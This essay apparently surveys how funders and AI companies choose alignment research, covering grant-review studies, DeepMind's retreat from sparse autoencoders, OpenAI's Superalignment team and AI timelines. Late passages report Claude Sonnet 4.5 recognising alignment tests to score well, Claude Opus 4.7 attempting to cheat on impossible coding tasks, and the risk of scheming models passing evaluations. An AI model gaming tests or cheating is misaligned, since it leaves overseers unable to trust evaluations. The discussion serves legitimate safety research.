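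Researchers' own plans are an imperfect guide too. The National Science Foundation reported on a study of some 85 significant advances in mathematics, chemistry, astronomy and earth sciences over 20 years. Only about half resulted directly from explicit research proposals. If funders had held all these scientists to their plans, some of the other advances might not have happened.

### Starting from the promise

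*Looking both ways*, a review of research on policy, points out that tracing forwards from research gives a different picture from tracing backwards from its effects. Tracing forwards has a big advantage for this question because it includes the research that failed to have an effect.

*Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) followed up 101 papers, published in leading journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. About 20 years later, 27 of the ideas had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one trial with a positive result. Five of the ideas had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using only one of those treatments widely.

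A success rate of 5 percent, or 1 percent on the stricter measure, suggests that a promise in a good journal is little reason by itself to expect a treatment. But a promise might still help identify the papers more likely to lead to one. The study had no comparison group of papers without such promises, and if only one in a thousand of those had led to a treatment, a promise would have been a very good sign.

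Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*. They followed more than 365,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2007. About 8 percent led directly to a patent, and about 31 percent produced a paper that a patent later cited. Basic and applied grants didn't differ systematically in how likely they were to be cited by a patent.

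This weakens the case for funding applied work on the grounds that it is more likely to be useful. It also doesn't support the opposite view, that usefulness comes mainly from curiosity. Patent citations are a rough measure of usefulness, since a patent can cite a paper that contributed little to the invention, and many useful results never lead to a patent. For instance, an AI company might adopt a new way of testing its models and never patent it.

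More importantly, "applied" is a crude label. A theory of change contains details that the label doesn't, such as who would use the result and what they would have to believe first. There is slight evidence that such details help. Project Retrosight studied 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and Britain, and found that projects with a clear clinical motivation tended to have wider effects, according to *Alzheimer’s Disease, and Breast and Prostate Cancer Research*. But 29 grants is a small sample, and Project Hindsight, which had a similar finding, looked only at successes.

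Ngo's point about Newton and Darwin therefore seems partly right. People are poor at predicting how research will eventually be used, and sorting projects into basic and applied doesn't help much. They may be better at judging whether there is a particular first user who wants the result.

### Do review scores predict success?

Reviewers have an easier job when they only have to predict whether a project will produce good science, because they can ignore what happens afterwards. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared reviewers' scores with the results of more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They adjusted for each scientist's publications, past grants, institution and career stage, so that reviewers got no credit for recognising a famous name.

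Better scores went with better results. When a score was worse by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average funded grant and one near the bottom sixth, the grant produced on average:

| Result | Difference |
|---|---|
| Papers | 7% fewer |
| Citations | 15% fewer |
| High-impact papers | 19% fewer |
| Patents that built on the work | 14% fewer |

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) then reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20 percent, since NIH now rejects most of the others. Among these, however, the scores poorly predicted which grants would be productive. Danthi and colleagues (2014) had already found no association between scores and citations among almost 1,500 grants for heart research.

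A score can predict averages across thousands of grants and still be nearly useless for choosing between two. Suppose scores and results have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and both follow a bell curve. If a funder compares two grants at random, the one with the better score will have the better results about 56 percent of the time.

Reviewers often disagree with each other. *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier et al., 2018) describes a close imitation of NIH's review process in which 43 scientists assessed 25 applications. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of different ones. However, NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the sample included no really bad applications, on which reviewers might have agreed more.

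The larger studies have the same limitation, because a rejected project usually has no results to measure. Reviewers may be quite good at recognising hopeless proposals, but the evidence would hardly show it. The studies also measure success mostly by citations. A reviewer who marks down risky work, as NIH reviewers apparently do when scientists apply to renew their grants, could predict well on average and still miss the few projects that matter most to a hits-based funder.

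So reviewers can probably separate weak proposals from good ones, but can't reliably rank the good ones. ARPA-E's experience fits this, since the projects its reviewers would have turned down did about as well in the short run as the rest. An alignment funder with 100 good applications and money for 30 shouldn't give much weight to the difference between those ranked 30th and 31st. It could draw lots, or let a programme director use her judgement.

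None of these reviewers was scoring a theory of change. A panel that ranks theories of change has to predict all the later steps as well as the science, and reviewers are unlikely to do this better than they predict citations.

### Plans that can't work

Finding a fatal flaw in a plan takes less foresight. Suppose the two researchers with the deception probe want to sell it to companies that rent a language model over the internet. These companies only exchange text with the model's developer and never see the activations, so they couldn't run the probe even if it caught every lie. A reader of the plan can see this without guessing how the experiments will turn out.

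Capecchi's reviewers wrongly doubted that his method would work, but their objection didn't depend on doubting its usefulness if it did. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's theorems would lead to a safer system if deep learning advanced quickly. Their objection would have applied even if MIRI had proved everything it hoped to, and it has held up better than that of Capecchi's reviewers.

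Two cases prove very little, and nobody seems to have tested how well reviewers find such flaws. Until someone does, a funder should expect some false alarms. Suppose that 20 out of 100 proposals have a fatal flaw. A careful reviewer notices 60 percent of these flaws, but also wrongly sees one in 10 percent of the 80 sound proposals, so she objects to 12 proposals correctly and to 8 by mistake. If the funder rejects all 20, it loses 8 sound projects. If it instead sends each applicant the objection and asks for a one-page reply, it can keep most of the benefit of the review and lose fewer sound projects. The applicants with the probe might reply that they will work with the developer instead, which would be a better plan.

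Some good researchers will still fail to convince the person reviewing their proposal. Based on the cases of scientists who had left their groups, Hindsight's investigators concluded that every field needs several funders, so that one funder's mistake doesn't end a line of research. In alignment, Coefficient Giving's size makes it harder for researchers to find other funding when it makes a mistake.

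## How do AI companies decide which of their own alignment research to continue?

Project Hindsight's investigators wanted every field to have several funders. A researcher inside an AI company has only one, her employer. Her manager can ask about her work every week and look at her results, so he doesn't have to guess from a two-page plan what she might do. If a project isn't making progress, he can quickly move her to another and she keeps her salary, whereas a researcher often has to look for a job when a grantmaker stops funding her.

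Companies also control things that outsiders can't easily buy, such as unreleased models and huge numbers of chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and that its leaders could approve or refuse "flex" requests for more in between, so a team could keep all its staff and still be unable to run its experiments. OpenAI also sets the terms on which outsiders study its systems. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), four outside groups, including Apollo Research and METR, are assessing its models' alignment and safeguards on site, under rules that cover the scope of their work and when they can publish it.

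### What Google DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

Companies rarely explain why they stopped a line of research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it stopped one in the December 2025 post that Ngo objected to. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it hoped would help reverse-engineer a whole network.

A model's activations are hard to read because each number plays a part in many concepts, and each concept is spread over many numbers. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites this list of numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from it. Researchers hope that each entry in the long list, called a latent, stands for one concept that people can understand, such as French text or a request for a recipe. In a simple version, training minimises

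‖x − x̂‖² + λS,

where x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, S measures how much of the long list is in use, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that use. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and worse reconstructions.

The team judged new designs by this trade-off, checking how well the model still predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the real activations, for a given number of active latents. Some designs scored better, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that nobody knew what a slightly smaller error showed about what SAEs could do, and that a perfect reconstruction, though it would have been wonderful, was never likely. The team feels it learned little about its main question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that made SAEs popular.

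A later experiment suggests that the measure could mislead badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

The DeepMind team learned more when it applied SAEs to a practical task. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported using them to detect users with harmful intentions. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on nearly as many from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). Some prompts were deliberately misleading, such as a dangerous request inside an instruction to repeat the text in capitals. The team expected that a probe using only a few readable latents would not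 pick up accidental patterns in the training data and so would work better on new prompts.

An ordinary probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstructions, which suggests that the SAE was losing information the probes needed.

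SAEs did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended in brackets. The team fixed this before comparing the probes. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned the formatting and done worse, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also relied on other negative findings, including some on making a model forget information. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that SAEs sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve performance. That evidence wasn't wholly independent because, according to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, its lead authors did the work in a training programme under DeepMind's Neel Nanda.

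The team then moved most of its effort elsewhere. It kept SAEs as a tool for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, and said it might return to SAE research if somebody made significant progress on the method's main problems. An outside funder could easily have missed all this, because if a grant had set milestones for reconstruction error, the project would probably have met them and still been rated as on track.

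### Two weeks to find something

The Google team now ties most projects to a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well. Each of these projects also has a proxy task, a measurable task where success counts as evidence of progress towards the North Star. If the North Star is finding hidden goals in future AI systems, the proxy task might be to train a model to have a secret goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can discover it. The team imposed these rules on itself. It says that Google gives it a lot of autonomy and that it isn't trying to prove its usefulness to the company.

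Exploratory projects can start without a proxy task, but they have a time limit. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Until then, researchers can follow their curiosity, though the team suggests stopping every few days to ask whether they have found anything interesting. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they've learned, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. They may invent the task after the fact, and it can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular change to the model. If they can't find one, the team recommends at most one extension, also with a time limit.

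One project it supervised compared a model trained to reason step by step with the ordinary model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of some sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model generate the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The researchers could not have proposed this test in a grant application, because the idea came from exploring how the models differed.

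Whether two weeks is too short depends on how quickly good ideas show promise. Suppose that one direction in ten is good, that bad ones never look good, and that every good one shows promise within eight weeks. A team that gives each direction eight weeks will need about 80 weeks to find a good one. If half of the good ones show promise within two weeks, a two-week limit cuts this to about 40 weeks, because the team can try four times as many directions in the same time. But if only a tenth of them do, the two-week limit raises it to about 200 weeks. The two limits are equally good if a quarter of good directions show promise within two weeks, and nobody seems to have measured this share in alignment research.

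Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has done well with looser rules. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear aim, then found a pattern in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to that character. This led to testable ideas, such as strengthening the pattern to make a model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's rules might well have ended the project before it got that far. Lindsey uses objective tasks as a final check, but he is wary of focusing on them too early.

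The DeepMind team admires this work and attributes it to Lindsey's good taste in problems and his early access to new models, which leave plenty to discover. It doubts that many of its readers have the same advantages. But DeepMind's own researchers also get early access to new models, so this isn't an obvious reason for them to keep such a short limit. The team says that work on new model designs needs longer, and that researchers who drop an approach after two weeks can try another one on the same problem.

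### When a proxy task stops tracking the goal

Researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal, as the team did with reconstruction error. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people start optimising for it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". It would get excellent scores on a test full of such admissions but miss any model that deceived people more carefully.

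Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. That figure is also uncertain, because the pattern might have contained something that caused bad behaviour by itself, although the DeepMind team doubts it. The figure would have meant very little if Lindsey's team had searched for the pattern that produced the most misbehaviour.

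The DeepMind team chooses a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards their North Star goal. If it wouldn't, they need another task. The team also tells researchers to keep looking for ways they could succeed at the task without making progress towards the goal, and to replace the task when that happens. It is suspicious of results from very small models or models built to misbehave, because those models' quirks may not carry over to the most advanced systems.

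This is a sensible test, but researchers who like a method can easily pass it. In early 2024, someone excited about SAEs might sincerely have said that a lower reconstruction error would be progress. The question is harder to avoid if someone outside the project asks it and the researchers write down beforehand which result would change their minds. Success on a proxy task is also little evidence that the later steps in a theory of change will happen, since a lie detector could pass every test and still never run in a product.

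### OpenAI's longer bet

Within days of DeepMind's post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal that DeepMind's team had given up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he gave two main reasons for still trying to understand neural networks fully. One is that it may be impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is scheming, whereas someone who can see how the model works might find out quickly. The other is that future AI will probably be very different from today's models, and researchers who know *why* a safety technique works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

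Gao was speaking for himself, but OpenAI has funded this kind of research. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the company called its work on training more interpretable models "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledged that mechanistic interpretability had so far been less immediately useful than other approaches.

The bet has produced some results. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, a set of parts that work together to produce the behaviour. The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team did this by training new models that were easier to understand, and he accepts that the technique can't by itself scale to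 the most advanced models.

Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback, and he thinks his field gets it. One of his tests is to write an explanation of when a feature is active, recreate the activations from the explanation alone, and see whether the model still works. This is stricter than DeepMind's old measure for SAEs because it tests the explanation as well as the reconstruction. It may be too strict for now, since every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests that researchers have thought of. They have to use weaker tests and gradually tighten them.

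Ambitious interpretability could improve for years without a manager knowing how far it was from being useful. DeepMind's team would rather judge it by whether it helps with practical tasks. One commenter on Gao's post went further and called full understanding unattainable, because a model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. The commenter also asked how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if its goal is only to explain models better. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that developers who train a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the signal, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to fool.

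Even the critic wanted somebody to do this research. Between them, the two companies are trying both approaches, but nobody planned this, and either could change its approach next quarter.

### Do companies underfund their boldest projects?

Drug research provides better evidence on this. *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* (Krieger and Nanda, 2021) studies a competition inside one of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies. (This is Ramana Nanda, the economist who wrote about the financial guillotine, not Neel Nanda of DeepMind.) The company wanted "transformative, breakthrough innovation" and thought its scientists were too quick to reject risky ideas. It received 165 applications, invited 12 teams to present, and gave four of them an average of about $2 million and 18 months away from their usual jobs.

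Employees who watched the presentations scored each project from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the company told them how much weight each quality should carry. They then divided an imaginary $100 among the four projects in their session. This allowed Krieger and Nanda to compare what people thought of a project with what they would spend on it. Here are two invented projects that come out equal under the company's weights:

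| Quality | Weight | Steady project | Bold project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to transform research | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Feasibility | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Team | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth of use | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Time to a first prototype | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The bold project should get as much money as the steady one, but Krieger and Nanda's estimates imply that it would get about $7 less. The average project got $25. The penalty grew with the gap between a project's scores for transformative potential and speed. A project that scored 5 for potential and 1 for speed lost $9.50, or 38 percent of the average amount.

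These employees divided hypothetical money and didn't choose the winners. Only 61 of the 141 people who scored projects took part in dividing the money. The panel that chose the winners seems to have been bolder. It funded three of the audience's top four projects, plus one that ranked ninth overall but third for transformative potential. One project is thin evidence, but it suggests that a company's leaders can want bold research more than its scientists do. Since the scientists propose the projects, many bold ideas may never reach the leaders.

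The explanation has changed a little since then. The 2021 draft emphasises a dislike of projects with great strengths and obvious weaknesses. Krieger, Nanda and colleagues (2022), in *Scoring and Funding Breakthrough Ideas*, put more emphasis on a general preference for projects that looked easy to carry out. Both versions predict that bold projects will do badly, but a company might fix the two problems differently, either by telling evaluators to tolerate a bad score on one quality or by setting the budget directly from the weighted scores.

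Krieger and Nanda have no data on how any of the projects turned out, so the cautious employees may have been right, though other research on drug development gives some reason to doubt that. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) found that novel drug candidates were less likely than incremental ones to win approval but more likely to inspire later drugs that succeeded. Firms seemed to care more about being able to judge a candidate than about what they would learn from it. *Developing Novel Drugs* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2018) concluded that drug companies invest too little in novel drugs because they are averse to risk.

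AI companies may not behave like drug companies, because a drug has to pass clinical trials before anyone can sell it, whereas an alignment technique has no such test and may never earn any money. But in both fields, much of what a company learns from bold work will help its rivals. That is a problem for the company, but not for a philanthropist who wants AI to go well.

### Why OpenAI pays outsiders

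OpenAI has given a similar reason for funding research outside the company. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains its grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the fund's total. It says that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are better placed to explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. OpenAI also wants some research that is "uncorrelated" with its own and would still matter if today's main methods fail to scale as it expects. OpenAI has no say in which projects the fund chooses.

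This is a reasonable theory of change for a portfolio. It's also an admission that a company's own process will tend to filter out certain ideas, which fits Krieger and Nanda's findings. But the division of labour makes adoption harder. Researchers who work on something because it isn't in any company's plans will later have to persuade a company to change those plans. They may also need the company's models to test their idea, and a grant doesn't guarantee access.

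### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI tried to protect long-term alignment research inside the company by setting up a team called Superalignment. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) laid out a theory of change in which the team would build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, check that this AI was itself aligned, and then use vast computing power to have it work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

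The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team had never received close to 20 percent, and that senior managers had routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew's 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team's share was around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

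One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year. If the promise meant 20 units in each of the four years, the team's share would have fallen from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth. If it meant 20 units in total, spread evenly, the share would have fallen from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. OpenAI could also have saved nearly all of the promised computing power for the fourth year, and could then have claimed to be on schedule when it closed the team.

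The team had published experiments on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, and Kahn doesn't report that the research had failed. But the team had lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever, who voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after that, though one said it had been a problem from the beginning. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. A clear theory of change and a public promise from its funder didn't save the team when the company's priorities changed.

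OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety work. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that in July 2026 the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times had reported that it had, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

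Outsiders could check a promise like the one to Superalignment more easily if the company stated it in chip-hours per quarter and published how many the team received. The company could still stop the research, but it would have to do so openly.

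## Does the evidence carry over to a field that may have little time?

OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade, and it gave its Superalignment team four years. The biologists on long Howard Hughes awards had no such deadline. A cancer treatment that arrives five years late still helps people who fall ill later, but a method for aligning superintelligence may be worthless if someone has already built an unaligned one. Most of the evidence on long grants comes from biomedicine, which also differs from alignment in who applies, how researchers measure success, and how many funders there are.

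### New researchers, citations and one large funder

The HHMI study found more breakthroughs among scientists who already had excellent records, so it can't show what someone two years out of university would do with the same freedom. Many people who apply for alignment funding have no record in the field. Some are distinguished in another subject, like the economists The Alignment Project supports, and others are just starting out. Beginners might gain more than established scientists from permission to fail, because one bad year can end a new career. But they are also less likely to know when to drop an idea. A funder also knows less about them, so it learns more from giving a short first grant to a beginner than to a professor.

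Resolution says that one limit on spending is a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams. It plans to hire experienced people rather than those who still need a lot of mentoring, and worries that this could hurt younger researchers' prospects. So Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant will mostly support the kind of people the HHMI evidence covers. Newcomers with their own ideas will have to find money elsewhere, and their funders have little evidence about how long a first grant should last.

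The biomedical studies mostly counted papers and citations. A citation shows that another scientist thought a paper worth mentioning, not that the paper helped any patients. Biologists can at least check later whether the work led to a treatment, but nobody can count the catastrophes that an alignment paper prevented. Citation counts can also be misleading: *Towards Monosemanticity* made sparse autoencoders popular, so it would probably count as a breakthrough in a citation study, yet DeepMind's team later moved most of its effort away from the method.

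*Alignment is not solved* describes what its author considers the best measure of alignment so far. An AI auditor tries to get a model to misbehave in a situation such as running a shopping service on the dark web, and another AI judges the result. By this measure, alignment improved a lot over six months of 2025. The author admits that the measure is very imperfect, and one of the models that did well, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had become much better at recognising tests. A funder that compared long and short grants by audit scores would also tend to favour the short ones, since a theorist's work might not affect any model for years.

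The number of funders matters because each of them makes mistakes. If a funder wrongly rejects a good project 40 percent of the time, a researcher with only one funder to try has a 40 percent chance of getting no funding, but that chance falls to 2.6 percent (0.4⁴) if she can apply to four funders who judge independently. NIH dominates the funding of American biology, but many separate panels judge its applications. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70 percent of the money that the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025, and it has far fewer people making decisions than NIH.

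This may change soon. Resolution is starting with only Coefficient Giving's money, but it thinks the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing could bring the field much more. New donors will help with this problem only if they judge projects for themselves. Until then, a strict rule about theories of change or early results does more damage at Coefficient Giving than it would at one funder among many.

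### The price of being late

Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that AI reaches a point where a project's result would come too late. A project that takes *T* years then finishes in time with probability (1 − *h*)ᵀ. For a seven-year project to be worth as much as a two-year one, its result has to be more valuable by a factor of

(1 − h)² / (1 − h)⁷ = 1 / (1 − h)⁵.

| Chance each year that time runs out | Two-year project is in time | Seven-year project is in time | How many times as valuable the long project must be |
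|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 81% | 48% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 64% | 21% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 49% | 8% | 5.9 |

At 10 percent a year, the long project will probably finish too late, but its result needs to be only 1.7 times as valuable as the short project's to make it an equally good choice. Research projects probably differ in value by much more than that. A funder might think a theory of how networks learn would be worth ten times as much as a better deception probe. If the two cost the same and are equally likely to work, that funder should choose the theory even at 30 percent a year.

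The calculation counts no value from a project until it ends. If the seven-year project delivers a fifth of its value after two years, the factor at 10 percent a year falls from 1.7 to about 1.5. Long projects also train people, who can move to more urgent work if the deadline turns out to be close. Short projects train people too, and Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* points out that work aimed at an early deadline builds a research community that can take on other problems if there is more time than expected.

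A funder also doesn't know the yearly chance, so it should average each project's chance of finishing in time across its guesses, rather than average the guesses themselves. Suppose it thinks 2 percent and 30 percent are equally likely. At the average of 16 percent, the long project would have to be 2.4 times as valuable as the short one. But at 2 percent both projects will probably finish in time, and at 30 percent even the short one will be late about half the time. Averaging the chances of finishing in time across these two cases gives a factor of only 1.5. A funder that is very unsure about the deadline should therefore penalise long projects less than its average guess suggests.

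A success may also be worth more if AI arrives later. Forethought estimates that the future will be 30 to 50 percent more valuable, provided AI doesn't take over, if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. This is mainly because an early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people will hold most of the power. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be three years away or ten. The seven-year project helps only if it is ten, so if success were worth the same in both cases, the project would have to be twice as valuable as the two-year one. If preventing a takeover is worth 40 percent more in the ten-year case, the seven-year project has to be only about 1.7 times as valuable.

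In a note it calls rough, Forethought also thinks funders should plan for AI arriving later than researchers who can start work immediately should. If AI arrives very soon, there won't be time to train enough people for a lot of extra money to be spent well.

### How much time is there?

Forecasts differ so much that they could justify any row of the table. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their forecasts, from April and May, for a commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such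 an AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

On the same assumption, the experts also gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying that by the 80 percent gives an overall chance of about 20 percent, or a little under 2 percent a year. At that rate, a seven-year project needs to be only about 1.1 times as valuable as a two-year one.

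Resolution, by contrast, believes superintelligence might arrive within a few years, though it doesn't give a probability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give probabilities in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In November they all expected that, unless somebody deliberately slowed development, 2027 would bring an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather fire its human researchers than give up the AI. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, which is equivalent to roughly 32 to 60 percent a year. If that rate continued, a seven-year project would have to be about 7 to 100 times as valuable as a two-year one.

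Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

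The later dates deserve some suspicion because the people who gave them have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, while experts had underestimated it less. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The 2050 median is for an AI that can do every office job, so it may be less wrong than the mathematics forecast was.

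Individual forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks a group of them. In 2025, Todd was the only one who moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. A funder that based the length of its grants on the latest forecasts might have lengthened them in 2025 and shortened them a few months later, when the projects had barely started.

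None of these forecasts gives quite the date a funder needs, because an AI that can do any office job might still be under human control, and alignment research would then be as useful as ever. Mowshowitz separates the arrival of such systems from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference. That point could come before or after these systems arrive, and governments or companies could postpone it by slowing AI development.

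### Can AI shorten a long project?

Resolution plans to use AI to make theory much faster. At 10 percent a year, if AI cut a seven-year project to four years, the project's result would have to be only 1.2 times as valuable as that of a project that still took two years.

Resolution says that coding agents have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025, and that AI can now do serious mathematics. As an example, it cites AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution also argues that theory suits automation better than experiments alone do. An AI can produce far more ideas than people have time to judge, so researchers need a quick way to discard the bad ones, and "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They can then test the remaining ideas in real models.

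A result in learning theory, the mathematics of how algorithms learn from data, shows how much time AI can save. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) proves that a training problem with no false solutions when data is unlimited can have them when data is limited. One of the researchers had proved the first results in 2021 but got stuck on the main conjecture. In August 2026 the team asked ChatGPT to test the conjecture numerically, and the results convinced them that it was true. ChatGPT then suggested a way to prove it. The first attempt was too weak, so the team had separate copies of the model write and check proofs, then rewrote the resulting argument themselves. The paper appeared in November. AI ended a five-year delay in about three months, although that doesn't mean it saved five years of work.

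In another case, people still did some of the hardest parts. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) settles which yes-or-no fact about a string of random bits reveals the most about a noisy copy of it. A team in Hong Kong turned the conjecture into an optimisation problem in 14 variables, which gave the project its strategy. AI models helped with much of the rest, though at some stages people had to tell them which estimates were missing. Lean, a program that checks proofs, then verified the whole argument.

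AI can help alignment theory projects finish in time only if it speeds them up more than it speeds up the development of dangerous AI. If it doubles the speed of both, a project takes half as long, but dangerous AI also arrives in half the time, so the project's chance of finishing first stays the same.

### Proving a theorem and knowing a model is safe

The main reply to this optimism is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped to write. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but deciding whether the theorem means that a real model is safe is a fuzzy one, and people may get such questions systematically wrong. Most 19th-century physicists, for example, believed that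 light travelled through an invisible "ether", and it took experiments and a new theory to change their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct such a mistake, because they might discover it only after a company has released a dangerous AI.

Bowkis and colleagues think AI could make these errors harder to spot. Developers train models on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks.

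Correct papers can still mislead if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that its next model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model would have produced the same reassuring results. The chance of scheming is then about 17 percent. The developer could check every proof in all ten papers without learning whether the assumption is true.

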